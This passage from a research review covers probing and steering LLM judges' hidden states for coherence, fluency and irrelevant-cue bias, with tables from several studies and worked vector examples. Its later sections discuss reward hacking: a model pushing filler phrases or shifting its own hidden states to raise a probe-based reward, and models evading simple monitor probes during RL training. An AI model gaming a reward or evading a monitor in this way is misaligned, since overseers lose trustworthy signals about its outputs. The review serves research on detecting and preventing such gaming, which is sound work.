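The two failures also need different remedies. A filter for improbable text could catch much of the gibberish, but it would miss the story of the burned shop because each of its sentences is ordinary. Training on pairs of consistent and contradictory stories should help with the shop story, but there is little reason to expect it to fix the scores of unreadable strings.

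## Reading and steering coherence inside a judge

A judge that rates a contradictory story too highly may still represent the contradiction in its hidden states. If so, developers could read coherence from those states or give it more influence on the score. Four studies from 2026 examine the internals of LLM judges for similar reasons. Only one explicitly tests coherence, and it reads the hidden states without changing them. The most thorough steering experiment concerns irrelevant cues, such as a note that other reviewers disliked an answer.

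### Features for coherence and fluency

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Rajarshi Haldar and colleagues had two judges, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-27B, each rate all 1,600 news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. Three experts had already rated the same summaries, and the team treated the median expert rating as correct.

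In SummEval, a coherent summary is well organised and builds from one sentence to the next, while a fluent one has well-formed sentences. One summary confuses two people in a football story, contradicts the score and ends with "click here for all the latest arsenal news news". Experts gave it median ratings of 1 for coherence and 3 for fluency.

The team recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its rating, and used sparse autoencoders to break it down into a few active features. A feature counted as selective for coherence if it was disproportionately active on summaries the experts rated 4 or 5, or on those they rated 3 or below. These are the counts at layer 53, near the end of both models. The shared-feature counts are calculated from the overlaps the paper reports.

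| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective for coherence | 74 | 57 |
| Selective for fluency | 42 | 60 |
| Selective for both | about 28 | about 18 |
| Expected for both by chance | about 16 | about 13 |

About two thirds of Gemma's fluency features also track coherence, compared with less than a third of Qwen's. The fluency and coherence sets are partly separate, and sampling noise doesn't explain the difference between them. When the team selected features on two halves of the data, the overlap in Gemma averaged 86 percent if they used the same criterion for both halves and 62 percent if they used different ones. In Qwen, the averages were 83 and 40 percent.

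However, the judges were given a different prompt for each criterion, and the fluency prompt left out the source article, so some of the separation may come from the prompts. Selecting both sets of features from hidden states recorded under a single prompt would remove that difference.

It is also unclear what the features represent. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's selective features mostly mention numbers, code or unrelated topics, and only a few, such as "generate coherent text", seem relevant. Features related to numbers make sense where the model is about to write a number, so some of them may have more to do with reporting a rating than with assessing the text.

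### What the reported scores leave out

Haldar and colleagues then trained probes to predict the expert ratings and tested them on 320 other summaries. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Method | Coherence, Gemma | Coherence, Qwen | Fluency, Gemma | Fluency, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
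| The judge's reported score | 0.500 | 0.590 | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Probe on the judge's five rating probabilities | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe on the full hidden state | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Probe on the selective features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.558 | 0.600 |

The fluency gap is the largest, but it comes mostly from the labels and the rubric. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries. The judges gave much lower ratings, probably in part because the lower-case summaries broke the rubric's formatting rules. Gemma matched the experts on 13 percent of summaries and Qwen on 25 percent, while a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them on 86 percent. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts was also below chance (−0.39).

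Both judges' rankings of the summaries still correlated modestly with the experts' (0.25 and 0.30). This pattern resembles the badly placed threshold that Villuri and colleagues describe. The second row of the table supports that reading, since a probe given only the rating probabilities closed most of the gap between the reported score and the feature probe.

The coherence result is smaller but more convincing. The experts' coherence ratings were almost evenly split between high and low, and refitting the judge's output helped Gemma very little and made Qwen worse. The feature probe still beat the best output-based score by 0.17 in Gemma and 0.09 in Qwen. A probe using 13 surface properties of the summary, such as length and punctuation, reached only 0.14.

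The probe might still have learned to recognise which system wrote a summary. SummEval's summaries come from 16 systems, and the same systems appear in the training and test data. A probe that recognised a weak system's output could predict low coherence without measuring it. Testing the probe on summaries from systems left out of its training data would address this. The team also didn't change any features, so the study doesn't show that the judges use them.

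### Reading preferences and reasoning quality

In a much larger study, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that prefers the wrong answer still has the information to choose the right one. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse of two answers looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, even after Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe on the judges' hidden states agreed with those labels 84.6 percent of the time.

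Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent, so a probe could do well by detecting length. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for shuffled labels. The hidden states evidently contain some information beyond those surface features, though less than the probe's original accuracy suggests.

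The benefit depended heavily on the benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage over the judges' verdicts tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the human label (a rank correlation of 0.90). On two benchmarks from India where judges rated one answer at a time, reading the hidden states gave no advantage. Haldar and colleagues did find an advantage with single ratings, but the Indian benchmarks had only 80 human scores each and covered different material, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

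The probes also transferred poorly. When Mukherjee and Sitaram left each benchmark out of the training data in turn and tested on it, the probe beat the judges' verdicts on only one of the eight benchmarks. A preference probe seems to learn what separates good answers from bad ones in a particular benchmark, so it wouldn't necessarily recognise a contradiction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, came closer to studying coherence. They had DeepSeek-V3 rate a smaller model's solutions to maths and science problems on five qualities. These included fluency and two qualities closely related to coherence: logicality (whether each step follows) and semantic consistency (whether the solution stays faithful to the problem).

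They then trained probes on the hidden states of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings. The probes generally scored 80 to 90 percent at separating high ratings from low ones and 50 to 60 percent at predicting the exact rating (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall). On most tasks, the probes beat the ratings the same models wrote by more than 20 points.

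But the labels came from another judge, DeepSeek-V3. If that judge gives a solution a lower logic score because it is badly written, a probe that predicts its scores well will do the same. Testing the logicality probe on clumsy but valid solutions and on elegant but invalid ones would show whether this happens.

### Steering a judge's bias in both directions

The findings above concern what a probe can read. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the hidden states and measured the effect on the score. They gave judges pairs of inputs with the same factual content, one of which included a cue that should not affect the rating, such as a claim that 87 percent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful (a popularity cue).

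From pairs in which the cue had changed the score substantially, they estimated a direction for each bias. They then tried two interventions:

- Adding the direction while the judge scored a clean answer, to see whether the score changed as if the cue were present.
- Subtracting it while the judge scored an answer with the cue, to see whether the original score returned.

Both worked. The figures below are for negative cues in Llama-3.1-8B, which rated answers from 1 to 10. The shift is the average distance scores must move to turn the original distribution into the steered one.

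| Negative cue | Shift from adding the bias direction | Average shift from random directions | Bias removed by subtracting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | 3.43 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.18 | 52% |

As a control, Xu and colleagues steered along random directions at the same layer and strength. Across six cues, the bias direction moved scores 5.9 to 11.1 times as far as the random ones did. The abstract's description of this as an order of magnitude is accurate only for the popularity cue, but the effect clearly depends on the direction as well as the strength of the steering.

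In another control, the team steered with the direction for a different bias. The shift was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. The bias directions may share a component that raises or lowers scores in general. A supposed coherence direction could contain the same component, in which case steering with it would change the coherence rating along with every other rating.

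Subtracting a bias doesn't fully fix the judge either. After the team subtracted the popularity direction, the rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.67. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed a length direction, which eliminated the judges' preference for longer answers but left their agreement with people unchanged. A judge that no longer rewards length or polish may still give too little weight to coherence.

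### Matched texts for a coherence direction

No published study seems to have fitted a coherence direction with fluency held constant and then used it to steer a judge. The first step would be to write texts in which fluency and coherence vary independently. The story of the burned shop can provide them, with a second beginning and a second ending:

| Beginning | "On Tuesday Ana unlocked its door." | "On Tuesday Ana searched its ashes." |
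| --- | --- | --- |
| "The shop survived Monday's fire untouched." | coherent | incoherent |
| "The shop burned to the ground on Monday." | incoherent | coherent |

Each beginning and each ending appears once in a coherent story and once in an incoherent one, so a detector of destruction or ashes would not separate the coherent stories from the incoherent ones. The experimenter also writes a clumsy version of each story ("Shop burn to ground in Monday"), which gives all four combinations of fluency and coherence. The experiment needs many such sets, with different events.

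Next, the experimenter runs the judge on each text and records its hidden state $h$ just before the rating. The prompt should ask about coherence after the story, since the signal that de Langis and colleagues found at a contradiction had often faded by the story's end. For the fluent versions, the coherence difference is

$$v_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{\text{survived, door}} - h_{\text{burned, door}}) + (h_{\text{burned, ashes}} - h_{\text{survived, ashes}})\right]$$

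Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the beginning, or only on the ending, cancels out. The rest depends on how the two fit together. The experimenter repeats the calculation for the clumsy versions and averages the results over all the stories.

The experimenter can compute a fluency direction $v_f$ from the same texts by subtracting each clumsy version from the fluent version of the same story. The experimenter can then project $v_f$ out of $v_c$, as Li and Kim did with their grammar probes, to remove any fluency that remains after matching.

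### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for fluency and the second for coherence. Fluent, coherent text is at (2, 2), fluent nonsense is at (2, 0), and clumsy but coherent text is at (0, 2).

An experimenter who shuffles the words of the good text damages both properties and might get a corrupted text at (0, 1). Subtracting it from the good text gives (2, 1), which looks like a quality direction but depends more on fluency than on coherence. Subtracting fluent nonsense from the good text instead gives (0, 2). To score a text, the experimenter multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

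| Comparison used | Direction | Score of fluent nonsense | Score of clumsy sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good text minus corrupted text | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Good text minus fluent nonsense | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |

The first direction would reward polished nonsense, even though it separates the good text from the corrupted one perfectly well.

The experimenter could keep the shuffled texts and remove fluency afterwards if the fluency direction is accurate. Projecting (1, 0) out of (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), which is pure coherence. But if the fluency direction came from texts that lost some coherence along with their fluency, it might be (1, 0.5). This is half of (2, 1), so projecting it out leaves (0, 0), which removes the coherence signal too.

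A confounded fluency direction can also spoil a good coherence direction. Projecting the fluency direction (1, 0.5) out of the coherence direction (0, 2) leaves (−0.8, 1.6). This new direction scores clumsy but coherent text at 3.2 and the good text at only 1.6, so the judge would penalise good prose. Removing fluency therefore cannot replace matched pairs, because the removal depends on them.

### What happened when a similar method edited reward models

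Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, applied much of this procedure to eight reward models to target reward hacking, where a response earns a high score through features that don't make it better. They paired good responses with versions of the same length and structure that contained one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat.

These reward models compute their score as $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w$ is a fixed vector. For each kind of flaw, the team took the pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response and averaged the differences between the two responses' hidden states. They then subtracted from $w$ its components along these average differences. On the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

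Experimenters have to check an edit's side effects on other abilities one at a time. On the hard part of RM-Bench, seven of the eight edited models improved overall, but one model's accuracy on maths fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent, and another's on code fell from 44.2 to 37.1 percent. The team also used RM-Bench to choose the strength of the edit, so the benchmark was not an independent check.

In their analysis, the flaw directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for style and elaboration. Removing the whole flaw direction from the reward models improved their preferences by 16.7 points. Removing only the part unrelated to style improved them by 5.3 points, and removing only style made them slightly worse. At a cosine of 0.40, projecting out style leaves about 92 percent of a flaw direction's length, so most of the effect can disappear even when most of the direction remains.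 The experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of steering again after removing fluency.

### Testing and strengthening the direction

A direction fitted on examples about burned shops may detect only destroyed objects. The next test should use kinds of incoherence absent from the fitting data, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger, a reversed cause and effect, or a cake inside a sigh. If the vegetarian is buying the burger for a nephew, the text should score as coherent. The direction would need to outperform both string probability and the judge's own refitted rating.

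Some evidence favors keeping the detector simple. Xu and colleagues trained two predictors of when a cue would lower a judge's score. The more complex one did better on familiar benchmarks (AUC of 0.93 against 0.85), but a linear one based on the bias directions did better on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.82 against 0.75).

To strengthen coherence in a reward model, the experimenter could reverse the *HARVE* edit and add the direction to $w$:

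$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \beta v$$

In the two-dimensional example, a reward model with $w = (2, 1)$ scores fluent nonsense at 4 and clumsy sense at 2. Adding the matched direction $(0, 2)$ to $w$ gives $(2, 3)$, which reverses the preference by changing the scores to 4 and 6.

Adding $v$ to the final hidden state would not achieve this, because it would change every response's score by the same amount, $\beta\,w^\top v$, and leave the ranking unchanged. Steering at an earlier layer can change some ratings more than others, but it may still mostly raise or lower them all together. The test of success should therefore be whether steering widens the gap in ratings between coherent and incoherent texts, not whether it raises the average coherence rating.

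An LLM judge has no vector $w$ for coherence, so the experimenter would have to amplify the difference in its hidden states. One way is to measure how far each text's hidden state lies from the average along $v$ and move it further in the same direction. The last few layers are a sensible place to start. Mukherjee and Sitaram changed a judge's choice between two answers by patching it a little over halfway through the network, but found that single ratings formed in the final tenth.

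The same intervention should leave fluency ratings nearly unchanged, and neither a random direction nor the direction for another quality should work as well. The experimenter also needs to confirm, with data not used to choose the intervention's strength, that the judge's factual and mathematical ratings have not got worse.

### When the score becomes a training target

Passing all these tests shows only that a direction works on texts written by others. If developers use the direction as a reward, training will in effect search for texts that score highly, and some of those may be unlike anything in the tests.

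The worked example can be extended with a third number that measures how often a text uses phrases like "therefore" and "as mentioned earlier". Suppose coherent texts use them slightly more often, so the fitted direction is (0, 2, 0.5). If the third number stays between 0 and 1 in ordinary writing, it changes the score by at most 0.5, which is easy to overlook. But a model trained to raise the score can learn to push that number much higher without becoming coherent. Fluent nonsense stuffed with such phrases, at (2, 0, 10), scores 5, while the good text at (2, 2, 0) scores 4.

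A model can also avoid contradictions by saying very little. "Ana went to a shop" can hardly contradict itself, but a story made of such sentences would be useless. In that case, the direction might be measuring coherence correctly, and the problem would be that only coherence is rewarded.

If the detector reads the hidden states of the model in training, that model could shift them along the rewarded direction while its writing stays much the same. Reading the hidden states of a separate, frozen model prevents this because the trained model can then influence the score only through the text, but the misleading phrases remain a problem.

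No one seems to have directly tested a coherence direction as a reward. The closest work is *Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad, Watts and colleagues, which concerns false claims. They trained probes on Gemma-3-12B to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked claims with web searches. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, the model being trained could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores contributed to the reward.

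The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, and 13 from the corrections fixing the claims they addressed. The best version also generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the probes to choose among them. Most of the benefit therefore depended on continuing to use the probes after training.

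Prasad and colleagues took two precautions that would also suit a probe for coherence. During training, their reward probes read the frozen original model. They also multiplied the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and for staying on topic, because the probe could not be expected to measure either. Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one quality from offsetting a very low score on another.

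Their result shows that training against a probe can work, but other probes have failed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models easily evaded simple probes as their responses grew longer during training. A coherence detector's scores on the trained model's own texts would need to be checked throughout training against those of human readers or a separate judge, whose ratings are never used in the reward. If the reward rises while those ratings stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the detector.

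A more cautious option is to use the probe only to label existing pairs of answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with their preference probe on LLMBar and trained a small model on the labels. The small model matched the human choice on 78.7 percent of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 46.3 percent after training on the judge's own verdicts and 82.5 percent after training on human labels. Its own writing was never scored, so training could not push it toward texts that fooled the probe, but it could still learn from pairs the probe had mislabelled.
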